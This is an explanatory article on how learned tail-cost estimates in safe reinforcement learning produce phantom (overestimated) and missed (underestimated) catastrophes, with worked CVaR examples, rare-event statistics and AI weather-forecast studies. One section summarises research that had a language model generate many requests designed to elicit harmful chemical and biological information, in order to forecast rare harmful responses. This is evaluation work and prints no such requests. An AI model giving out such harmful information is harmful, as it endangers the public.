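# Phantom and Missed Catastrophes in Learned Estimates of Tail Cost

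## What are phantom and missed catastrophes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trying actions and observing the results. Some agents must also avoid rare disasters, so they use a learned estimate of how bad each action's worst outcomes are. A phantom catastrophe is a disaster that exists only in this estimate, which leads the agent to avoid an action that is safe enough. A missed catastrophe is a real danger that the estimate leaves out, so the agent takes an action it should have avoided.

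At each step the agent is in some state, its current situation, and picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward and a separate cost that measures harm. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses ships in the Singapore Strait as an example. A ship there repeatedly changes speed or heading in crowded water, and it must stay out of restricted zones and away from other vessels. Learning by trial and error on real ships would risk collisions, so the agent learns from records of past traffic.

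The cost return of an action is the total cost that follows it:

$$Z(s,a) = c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots$$

Here $c_0$ is the immediate cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the other terms are the costs of later steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives distant costs less weight. $Z$ is random because the same action in the same state can lead to different futures.

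A cost budget is the limit an estimated cost must stay under. In Brahmanage and Kumar's method, the agent drops any action whose predicted cost return exceeds the remaining budget before it compares rewards. Their prediction is an average, but a risk-averse agent can apply the same test to a measure of the worst outcomes.

The agent does not know $Z$, so it learns a cost critic, a function (usually a neural network) that predicts the cost return from a state and an action. After each step, the learner adds the observed cost to the discounted prediction for the next state, and moves its prediction for the previous state and action slightly towards that sum. Because each prediction depends partly on another, an error in the prediction for one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

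An ordinary critic predicts only the average return. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, two actions can have the same average and very different risks. For example, an action that always has a cost of 0.5 and one that has a cost of 100 once in 200 tries and otherwise 0 both average 0.5. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of returns, often as a list of quantiles. The 0.95-quantile, for instance, is the cost that 95% of outcomes do not exceed. To learn it, training penalises a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles where 95% of the observed outcomes lie below it.

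### Tail cost and the running example

The tail fraction, written α, is the share of worst outcomes that a risk-averse agent looks at, for example the worst 5%. The tail cost is the average cost return over that share. The measure comes from finance, where it goes by the names expected shortfall and conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that the two names denote one quantity, and they describe it as the "average loss in the worst 100α% cases". In terms of quantiles,

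$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the $u$-quantile of the cost return. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses this formula for a safety constraint: the tail cost of the cost return must not exceed a fixed budget.

From here on, higher numbers are worse and α is the worst fraction of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, label the tail cost by its confidence level, so their 0.95 is an α of 0.05 here. Much of reinforcement learning uses returns, where higher is better, and averages the lowest ones. Reversing the sign of a return gives a cost, so a tail value of −10 is a tail cost of 10, and a spuriously low value is a spuriously high cost.

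Now take an action that ends in a disaster costing 100 with probability 0.005 and otherwise costs nothing. Call it the risky action. Its average cost is 0.5. At α = 0.05 the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the disasters, which fill half a percentage point, and of harmless outcomes, which fill the other four and a half. The tail cost is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 100 + 0.045 \times 0}{0.05} = 10.$$

With a cost budget of 5, an agent that judges actions by average cost accepts the risky action, while an agent that judges them by tail cost refuses it. Refusing is correct for an agent meant to avoid rare disasters. There is also a safe action whose cost is always 0, so its average and tail cost are both 0.

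The number 10 takes some care to get. Many papers, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* among them, also write the tail cost as a conditional average: the mean of $Z$ given that $Z$ is at least its (1−α)-quantile. For smooth distributions the two versions agree. For the risky action the 0.95-quantile is 0, every outcome is at least 0, and the conditional average is just the ordinary average of 0.5. If one changes "at least" to "more than", only the disaster is left and the answer becomes 100. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the treatment that distributions with such jumps need. In their phrase, CVaR "splits the atom": it takes from the lump of probability at zero only as much as it needs to fill the worst 5%. They also give a form that needs no quantiles, the minimum over all numbers $x$ of

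$$x + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(Z-x,\,0)]}{\alpha}.$$

For the risky action, the minimum is at $x = 0$ and equals 0.5/0.05, which is again 10. The detail matters because an agent that used the conditional average would accept the risky action under a budget of 5, even if it knew the odds perfectly.

A coarse list of quantiles can have the same effect. The standard design divides the probability range into equal slices and puts one quantile in the middle of each. With 51 quantiles, the highest is roughly the 0.99-quantile, where the cost of the risky action is still 0, so even a critic that learned all 51 exactly would give a tail cost of 0. With 200, the highest is the 0.9975-quantile, where the cost is 100, and the average over the top ten is exactly 10. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, trained critics with 51 quantiles on small arcade games and also examined ready-made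 critics with 200.

### Wrong numbers and wrong decisions

Phantom and missed catastrophes are errors in estimated tail cost that change a decision. In a phantom catastrophe, the true tail cost is within the budget but the estimate is above it. In a missed catastrophe, the true tail cost is above the budget but the estimate is within it. An overestimate or underestimate that falls on the same side of the budget as the true cost is neither. Prasad makes this distinction for whole learned distributions, which can be wrong in ways that affect nobody's decision or wrong exactly where somebody relies on them.

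| Action | True tail cost | Estimate | Decision at a budget of 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 | 20 | Refuse | Overestimate, right decision |
| Risky | 10 | 0 | Accept | Missed catastrophe |
| Safe | 0 | 4 | Accept | Overestimate, right decision |
| Safe | 0 | 20 | Refuse | Phantom catastrophe |

An estimate of 20 for the risky action is twice the true value but does no harm. The same estimate for the safe action makes the agent reject a useful option, and if the agent also refuses the risky action, as it should, it has nothing left to do. Whether an error matters depends on how far the action's true tail cost is from the budget. Both actions in the example are 5 away, which leaves room for fairly large errors, but an action whose true tail cost is 4.9 becomes a phantom catastrophe as soon as the estimate is slightly too high.

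Overestimating the cost of the risky action does no harm if the agent only checks whether the estimate exceeds the budget. Many algorithms instead subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the gap between estimated cost and budget, so doubling the estimate changes the tradeoff between reward and cost. The size of the estimate also matters when every available action exceeds the budget and the agent falls back on the one with the lowest estimate.

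Both errors occur in practice. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes a planner that searches a tree of possible futures and cuts off branches when its cost critic estimates that their cost is too high. When the critic overestimates, the planner loses a branch, so it stays safe but may be needlessly cautious. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error, in which an underestimated cost makes dangerous states look "deceptively safe" and the prospect of reward draws the agent into them.

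*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably a phantom catastrophe in a maze with two routes to a goal. The budget is again 5 and α is again 0.05. The short route costs 2 in most episodes and 20 when a guard is present, which has probability 0.15 in one version of the maze and 0.10 in another. The long route always costs 4. The short route's average cost is within budget (4.7 or 3.8), but a guard appears in more than 5% of episodes, so its tail cost is 20 and the long route is correct. An established risk-averse algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, learned to take the long route in six of ten training runs at the higher guard probability and in three of ten at the lower one. When it failed, it could get stuck taking neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimated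 cost for the long route. They infer this from the agent's behaviour, but it is plausible because an overestimate of little more than 1 would put the long route over budget.

### Caution about a danger that has not yet struck

Whether an alarm is a phantom depends on the true odds of disaster, and a clean record is weak evidence about those odds. If the risky action has a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each time, an agent that takes it 100 times has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of seeing no disaster. An agent that still refuses the action after 100 harmless trials is right to do so, even though it looks overcautious.

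Economists call the same situation the peso problem. In the 1970s Mexican bank deposits paid much higher interest than American ones, although Mexico had kept the peso fixed to the dollar for more than twenty years. The gap looked like a flaw in the market until 1976, when the peso fell by 46%. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that prices that take account of extreme possibilities can make markets look flawed "even if they are not".

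This makes phantoms hard to count from experience alone. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on a critic that estimates the worst future violation of a safety limit rather than a tail cost. For every step the trained agent took in evaluation, they compared the critic's classification of the action with what happened in the rest of the episode. In the three of five simulated control tasks where violations occurred, the critic had classified as safe 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that were followed by a violation. Across all five tasks, it had classified as unsafe 9.2% to 32.4% of the steps that were not followed by one.

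A single critic can therefore err often in both directions. However, the percentages are not rates of phantom and missed catastrophes, because the labels depend on what happened afterward. If a danger was real but luck or good steering averted it, the alarm still counts as false. On two of the tasks, no violation occurred in 20,000 steps, so every alarm there counts as false. Likewise, a later blunder can make a correct "safe" look like a miss. The alarm figures also leave out every flagged action that the agent passed over, since it drew 16 candidate actions at each step and executed a flagged one only if the critic had flagged all 16. A cleaner test needs the true distribution, which Prasad approximated in a simulator by restarting from the same state and playing out the same action 2,000 times.

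Two kinds of uncertainty underlie phantom and missed catastrophes. One is randomness in the world, such as the risky action ending in disaster once in 200 tries, which no amount of data removes. The other is the learner's ignorance about whether the rate is one in 200 or zero, which data can reduce. A distributional critic is supposed to represent only the randomness, but Prasad notes that its learned spread mixes the two.

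A learner estimating a rate of one in 200 from limited experience can overestimate or underestimate it. The questions are which error dominates with which training data, and how each error changes under tail weighting, when the agent judges actions by their tail cost instead of their average cost. Tail weighting raises the estimated cost of the risky action from 0.5 to 10, and it might magnify mistakes about disasters as well as the weight given to the disasters themselves.

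## What does a training set with few disasters do to a tail estimate?

Suppose a log contains 100 trials of the risky action, whose true tail cost is 10. A learner that has only this log can compute the tail cost as if the 100 outcomes were the true distribution. This plug-in estimate is the average of the five costliest outcomes, so each disaster in the log, at a cost of 100, adds 100/5 = 20 to it.

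How many disasters the log contains is a matter of luck. The chance of exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \binom{100}{k}\,0.005^k\,0.995^{100-k}.$$

The table below shows the result and the same count for a milder action that ends in the same disaster once in 500 tries. The milder action's true tail cost is 0.002 × 100/0.05 = 4, which is within the budget.

| Disasters in the log | Plug-in tail cost | Decision at a budget of 5 | Share of logs, risky action (true tail cost 10) | Share of logs, milder action (true tail cost 4) |
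|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Accept | 61% | 82% |
| 1 | 20 | Refuse | 30% | 16% |
| 2 or more | 40 or more | Refuse | 9% | 2% |

No log gives the true value of 10 for the risky action, because the estimate moves in steps of 20. Yet the average over all possible logs is almost exactly 10, since a log contains half a disaster on average. A minority of large overestimates balances a majority of zeros. Any one learner gets one log, though, and six times out of ten that log leads it to accept an action it should refuse. A researcher who trained many agents this way and averaged their errors would find next to no bias, although most of the agents had missed the catastrophe. (In finance the average is often off as well: Pitera and Schmidt (2022), in *Estimating and Backtesting Risk Under Heavy Tails*, found that plug-in estimates systematically understate risk.)

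For the milder action, the same procedure produces a phantom catastrophe in 18% of logs. A single disaster in 100 trials raises the estimate to five times the true value.

More data removes missed catastrophes faster than phantoms. With 1,000 trials, each disaster adds only 2 to the estimate, so the learner refuses an action after seeing three or more. It then fails to refuse the risky action 12% of the time instead of 61%, but it wrongly refuses the milder one 32% of the time instead of 18%. The milder action is close to the budget, and 1,000 trials are enough to include a few disasters but too few to estimate their rate precisely. With 10,000 trials, the learner almost always refuses the risky action, but it still refuses the milder one about 11% of the time.

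### What a clean record shows

The commonest log of 100 trials contains no disaster. If the probability of disaster is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three: after $n$ trials without a failure, 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for $n$ above 30 to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications at all.

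After 100 clean trials, the bound on the disaster probability is 3%, which corresponds to a tail cost of 0.03 × 100/0.05 = 60. The plug-in estimate is 0, but the log is compatible with a tail cost twelve times the budget of 5. That budget corresponds to one disaster in 400 trials, so bringing the bound down to it takes 1,200 clean trials. An agent that required that many would rarely accept a risky action. Even the milder action, which is within the budget, has only a 9% chance of getting through 1,200 trials without a disaster.

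*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% describes the test, meaning that if the failure rate were above the bound, a clean record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring. The probability that the action is dangerous, given the clean record, also depends on what one believed beforehand. Suppose an engineer thinks an action is equally likely to have the one-in-200 disaster rate or to be harmless. A clean log of 100 has a 61% chance under the first assumption and is certain under the second, so the probability of danger falls from 50% to 0.61/1.61, or 38%. An engineer who started with a 90% probability of danger should still be at about 85%.

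The numbers are much worse for self-driving cars, which Zhao and colleagues studied. For a target of one fatality in ten billion miles, the rule of three requires 30 billion miles without a fatality. Waymo, which had the most prominent test fleet, had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles when they wrote. The rule also assumes a constant failure rate, which a software update or a move to different roads can change. Zhao and colleagues propose combining the road data with what engineers can justify about a design before road testing, and using the most pessimistic assumption that still fits for whatever they cannot justify.

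### Logs of careful operators

The counts so far assume that the log samples the conditions the agent will face. Logs of careful operators usually do not, which makes missed catastrophes more likely. A good ship's pilot might take a narrow channel only in clear weather. If the disaster rate in clear weather is one in 1,000, about 90% of logs with 100 passages contain no disaster. Longer logs would not help an agent that must use the channel in all weathers, because the estimate would converge on the clear-weather rate.

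Human intervention removes still more of the evidence. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that a person stops whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last recorded state is harmless, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. Existing methods treat all such data as equally safe.

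Xue and colleagues make up for missing accidents by simulating them. They ask a language model to turn a verbal description of the safety rule into a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule, then generate accidents with a learned model of how the robot moves. On simulated tasks with accident-free logs, adding this method to existing algorithms improved safety by over 400%. The strict cost function also marks some harmless states as dangerous, so they check what share of the safe data it flags and have the language model revise it if the share falls outside a preset range.

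Even when the log contains a disaster, the learned estimate may miss the danger in the steps leading up to it. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes a cost critic for simulated highway driving that was trained on labels marking only the moment of each violation. The critic predicted a high cost at the final unsafe configuration and almost none elsewhere, even where the car was already dangerously close to other vehicles.

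*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains why such errors matter more for costs than for rewards. A reward critic only has to rank the actions correctly, whereas an agent compares a cost critic's output with a budget. A cost critic that ranks every action correctly but underestimates all their costs therefore still lets dangerous actions through.

A critic also has to generalise from the states in the log to others, and with few disasters this adds another bias. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied the simplest version of this problem, fitting a curve that gives the probability of a rare event from a few measured factors. In their main example, war, only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, or 0.34%, were of pairs at war. They showed that the fitted probabilities of rare events are too low on average.

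To see why, imagine sorting all cases by how dangerous they look. The many harmless cases show precisely how far the harmless region extends towards danger. The few disasters show much less about how far disasters extend the other way, since the mildest-looking disaster in a small sample almost always looks worse than the mildest one possible. The fitted boundary therefore lies too far towards the dangerous end. For a simple case, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the bias in the log-odds,

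$$\frac{\bar\pi - 0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of the event. With 1,000 trials at 0.5%, the odds come out about 10% too low. This is small next to the luck of the draw, since the number of disasters in such a log typically varies by about 45% around its average of five. However, it makes missed catastrophes slightly more likely in every log, and it grows as events become rarer.

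### An agent's own experience

An agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes early on, so its record usually contains more disasters than a careful operator's. Some of these happen because the agent is still unskilled, so its data can make an action look dangerous even if a skilled agent could follow it up safely. A critic that learns from whole recorded episodes learns to overestimate the danger of such actions, while one that updates step by step, using predictions for the current policy, can gradually correct the error. As the agent improves, it has fewer accidents, and its newer data resemble a careful operator's.

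The agent also uses its estimates to choose which actions to try again. An early disaster can therefore leave a lasting phantom catastrophe, because the agent may avoid the action and never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate. If it wrongly accepts a dangerous action, it will keep collecting evidence about it.

### Data enriched with failures

Disasters are more informative than harmless trials, so engineers often build training sets that overrepresent them. They keep every recorded crash and only a sample of the uneventful trips, or they duplicate the crashes or generate synthetic ones. King and Zeng recommend the first method for studying wars, since it can save up to 99% of the cost of collecting data and loses little information. Without a correction, however, this method produces many phantom catastrophes.

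Suppose that 0.5% of all trials end in disaster and an engineer discards harmless trials until the two are equally common. For every disaster there were 199 harmless trials, and now there is one. A situation with an average risk, which used to have odds of 1 to 199, now appears to have odds of 1 to 1, a risk of 50%. The same happens in every situation, because the engineer has removed the same share of the harmless trials everywhere. In general, the odds rise by the factor

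$$\frac{\bar y/(1-\bar y)}{\tau/(1-\tau)},$$

where τ is the true share of disasters and $\bar y$ is their share in the training set. Here the factor is 199, and dividing the predicted odds by 199 undoes the distortion. King and Zeng make the same correction by subtracting the logarithm of this factor from the constant term of the fitted curve. Alternatively, one can weight the training examples, in this case by 0.01 for each disaster and 1.99 for each harmless trial, which works better when the shape of the fitted curve is wrong and the sample is large. Both methods need the true share of disasters, which a balanced data set no longer contains.

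An action that ends in disaster once in 2,000 tries has a true tail cost of 1. A critic trained on the balanced data without correction predicts a disaster risk of about 9% for it. The tail covers only the worst 5% of outcomes, so predicted disasters fill it and the estimated tail cost is 100, the highest possible. The agent should refuse actions that end in disaster more often than once in 400 tries, but with the uncorrected estimates it would refuse any that do so more often than about once in 79,000.

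van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the distortion in medical prediction. They simulated patient data in 24 settings, with 2,500 or 5,000 patients and events as rare as 1%, and repeated each setting 2,000 times. They then compared models trained on the original data with models trained after discarding patients without the event, duplicating those with it, or creating synthetic ones. At a 1% event rate, the balanced models overestimated the log-odds by at least 4.5, which is about a ninetyfold overestimate of the odds. The formula above predicts a factor of 99. Balancing did not make the models any better at telling patients with the event from those without it, and adjusting the constant term afterwards removed the overestimate.

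They also predicted ovarian cancer in real patients, 20% of whose tumours were malignant. Using the balanced models to treat patients with an estimated risk of 30% or more would have been worse than treating nobody, because so many healthy patients would have exceeded the threshold. Balancing seems to help at a fixed threshold, but lowering the threshold worked just as well. At a 1% event rate and a threshold of 50%, the models trained on the original data typically identified no patients with the event, and either change fixed this.

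These experiments cover only logistic regression. For other methods, *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* reports that Welvaars and colleagues found resampling could help some models rank patients better, but that the models often predicted too many events.

The correction applies to data selected by outcome. If an engineer sends a test car through icy junctions more often and records everything that happens there, the crash rate at icy junctions stays correct, and King and Zeng's analysis requires no correction. But selecting by outcome can also select by circumstances. King and Zeng give the example of a study that compares a hospital's liver cancer patients with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients differ from the sample in having sought medical care, so seeking care may wrongly appear to be a risk factor.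 A car company could make the same mistake by comparing crashes reported by customers with its own uneventful test drives.

### Demonstrations of safe behaviour only

Demonstrations by an expert who never causes harm contain no disasters, and the resulting error depends on how the learning method treats their absence. A cost critic trained on such data learns a cost of 0 everywhere and misses every danger. Constraint inference instead uses what the expert did not do as evidence. Given the reward the expert was pursuing, it computes what an agent maximizing only that reward would do. Wherever the expert gave up reward, it infers that a safety rule prevented the expert from earning more.

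A training set with few disasters tends to produce phantom catastrophes. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that learning constraints from demonstrations typically yields ones that "forbid all behavior that the expert did not take". The learner often acts partly at random during training, so it has some chance of reaching every state. The constraint that separates it most sharply from the expert then forbids every state the expert never visited.

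Kim and colleagues tried to infer the walls of a simulated maze from expert demonstrations of ten tasks, each with a different goal. A four-legged robot could walk through the walls but incurred a cost for doing so. Demonstrations of a single task led them to infer walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Inferring the walls separately for each task and then combining the results also failed. Training a single constraint on all ten tasks roughly recovered the real maze, because a corridor that the expert had no reason to use in one task was the best route in another.

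*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) shows how little can be learned from safe behaviour alone about what is unsafe. In a grid of 25 cells, any set of cells might be unsafe, which gives $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possibilities. Each new cell that a demonstrator visits must be safe, which halves the number. After four demonstrations, 256 possibilities were left, as there would be if eight cells were still undetermined. The paper's method then generated routes better than the demonstrated ones. Since the demonstrator did not take them, each must contain at least one unsafe cell, and this reduced the 256 possibilities to 3.

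A learner still has to choose among the remaining possibilities, and its choice determines which error it makes. If it forbids every unvisited cell, it predicts phantom catastrophes. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) explains that many methods avoid excessive caution by choosing the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. These methods can miss a danger that no demonstrator was tempted to approach, because the danger didn't affect anyone's route.

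Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extend the idea of generating better routes to robots whose movements the learner must also infer from the demonstrations. In simulation, their method used no unsafe data but produced safer behaviour than existing methods that learn constraints from logs and do use unsafe data. It assumes that the demonstrators' routes were at least locally optimal, so if a demonstrator avoided a good route out of habit, the method would treat that route as dangerous. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions, they no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but the agents they trained with the recovered constraint were as safe as the experts and earned more reward.

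Some states that look like phantoms in the inferred constraint are real dangers. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint inference recovers both the failures and the states from which failure is unavoidable. For a fast car, these include the stretch of road just before a wall. The interrupted robot logs record such states as safe. For a vehicle with better brakes, part of that stretch would be a phantom.

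### Forecasting disasters from near misses

A log without disasters is more informative if it records how close each trial came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this kind of information to predict chatbot failures too rare to show up in testing. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 requests meant to elicit harmful information. They computed the probability that the model under test would respond to each request with a particular harmful answer. This probability was often tiny but not zero, so even a request the model would almost always refuse provided some information about the risk.

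They tried to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests using a test set of only 100 to 1,000. This requires an assumption about the shape of the tail beyond the test data, and they compared two methods that make different assumptions. Both convert each probability $p$ to a score, −log(−log $p$). The Gumbel-tail method takes the ten highest scores, plots the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed each one, and extends a straight line through the points. The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

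Averaged over four models, the Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) and the log-normal forecasts by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors raised their average. The absolute errors were below 0.02 because the probabilities were so small.

On the same data, the Gumbel-tail method tended to overestimate the risk and the log-normal method tended to underestimate it. They gave underestimates 34% and 72% of the time, where an unbiased method would do so half the time. The direction of the error depended on the assumed shape of the tail. The log-normal method's bell curve falls off faster than the Gumbel-tail method's straight line, so it gives lower extremes when extended far beyond the data. More data did little to correct a poor choice of shape: when the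 test set grew from 100 to 1,000 requests, the Gumbel-tail error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude and the log-normal error by less than 0.1.

The Gumbel-tail method can also underestimate the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example with 250 test prompts, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

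The forecast can be wrong for three reasons. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set, the forecast is too low.

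## Do learned models under-predict extremes missing from their training data?

Neural networks trained on past weather do under-predict extremes unlike anything in their training data, but much of the under-prediction that researchers have reported has other causes. Weather forecasting offers far more evidence on this question than a log with a handful of disasters, which shows little about how a learned estimate behaves beyond the worst case on record. These networks now rival the best physics simulations in everyday accuracy, and researchers can check thousands of their forecasts of heatwaves and storms against what happened. The forecasts don't affect the weather or determine which storms occur, so an agent's choices play no part in the errors.

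### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by running again on its own output. For training, they used data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. They measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

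Sun and colleagues trained five versions of the network. The first used all the data. The second left out every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three steps of the hurricane scale. The third, a control, left out a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones. The fourth left out strong cyclones only in the western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic. The team trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

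| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Storms strengthen much as observed, but stay somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed | Same as with everything |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in one ocean | Storms in that ocean strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023, is a typical case. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the full version, and from the control, reached Category 5 pressure. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none went below 980 hPa in five days, which would be a moderate Category 3 storm. Nothing in those forecasts indicated that they were wrong.

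When the forecast began a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would strengthen for about a day and then nearly stop strengthening. When the forecast began a day after, from a state more extreme than any tropical weather in the training data, that version predicted that the storm would weaken. Both forecasts drifted towards the edge of the range covered by the training data.

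This problem did not show up in ordinary accuracy scores. The version trained without strong cyclones did as well as the others on global weather, cyclone tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms.

The network's training data did include pressures below 988 hPa, since storms outside the tropics often reach them. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water releases, and the relation between pressure and wind differs. Low pressures in storms outside the tropics did not help the network predict tropical cyclones. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help, because they work in the same way. The version trained without strong western Pacific cyclones forecast 3 of the 13 test storms in that region about as well as the full version did. Its remaining shortfall may simply reflect fewer examples,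 as the western Pacific supplied about half of the strong cyclones.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the model failed because it ignored physics. In a real cyclone, wind and pressure balance each other in a known way. Neither the full version nor the one trained without strong cyclones reproduced this balance near the centre, yet the full version still forecast the strong storms. The missing examples therefore explain the failure better. The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme, although they expect the result to apply to other models that learn in the same way.

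### Broken records and average forecasts

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for weather beyond the historical data instead of deleting extremes. They defined a record as the highest or lowest value between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month and each cell of a quarter-degree grid. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can count many times because it covers many cells.

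Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The AI models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on records at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather beat the record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit soft cap on the forecasts, and take it as strong evidence that the models cannot extrapolate.

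Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) revisited the comparison on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record* and published the counts. Two days ahead, the three AI models forecast 50% to 61% as many heat records as occurred, and 41% to 50% as many wind records. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead and 38 ten days ahead, compared with 2,676 that occurred. HRES forecast over 4,400 wind records at both lead times.

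FuXi had the same training data at two days and at ten, so missing extremes alone cannot explain this drop. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, reply to Zhang and colleagues that the cause is largely what the models train to output. Most such models learn by minimising squared error. For an uncertain outcome $Y$ and a forecast $x$,

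$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2.$$

The forecast affects only the second term, which is smallest when $x$ is the average of all possible outcomes. If today's weather leaves a one-in-ten chance of 42 °C next week and otherwise leads to 35 °C, the best forecast under squared error is 35.7 °C. With a record of 40 °C, the model never forecasts a new record in this situation, although one occurs one time in ten. Further ahead, the possible outcomes spread out and their average becomes flatter. HRES instead computes one possible outcome, which can contain extremes about as often as the real atmosphere does, though frequently in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

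Even the growth of the error with the record margin does not require a cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that a perfect forecast of the average, $\mu$, is too low on average whenever one looks only at outcomes above some threshold $u$:

$$\mu - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y > u] < 0,$$

and that raising $u$ can only make the gap wider or leave it unchanged. Take a day whose possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a record of 40 °C. The perfect average forecast is 38 °C. On days when the record falls, it is 3.1 °C too low on average. On days that beat the record by at least 2 °C it is 4.7 °C too low, and at a margin of at least 4 °C it is 6.6 °C too low. This is nearly a straight line, like the one Zhang and colleagues found.

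Their result is therefore compatible with a failure to extrapolate but does not demonstrate one. The cyclone experiment is stronger evidence, because its model versions shared a training procedure and differed only in their data. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI weather models, allows for both causes. It derives a bound in which the muting of extremes depends on the training objective and the training data, and not on the design of a sufficiently large network.

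### Scoring only the extremes that occurred

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken also distorts comparisons between models, because false alarms go unpenalized. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The forecast with the best expected score is then $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y > u]$, the average among extreme outcomes, however unlikely those outcomes are. In the running example, a cost critic that predicts a cost of 100 for every action, including the safe one, gets a perfect score if it is tested only on trials that ended in disaster.

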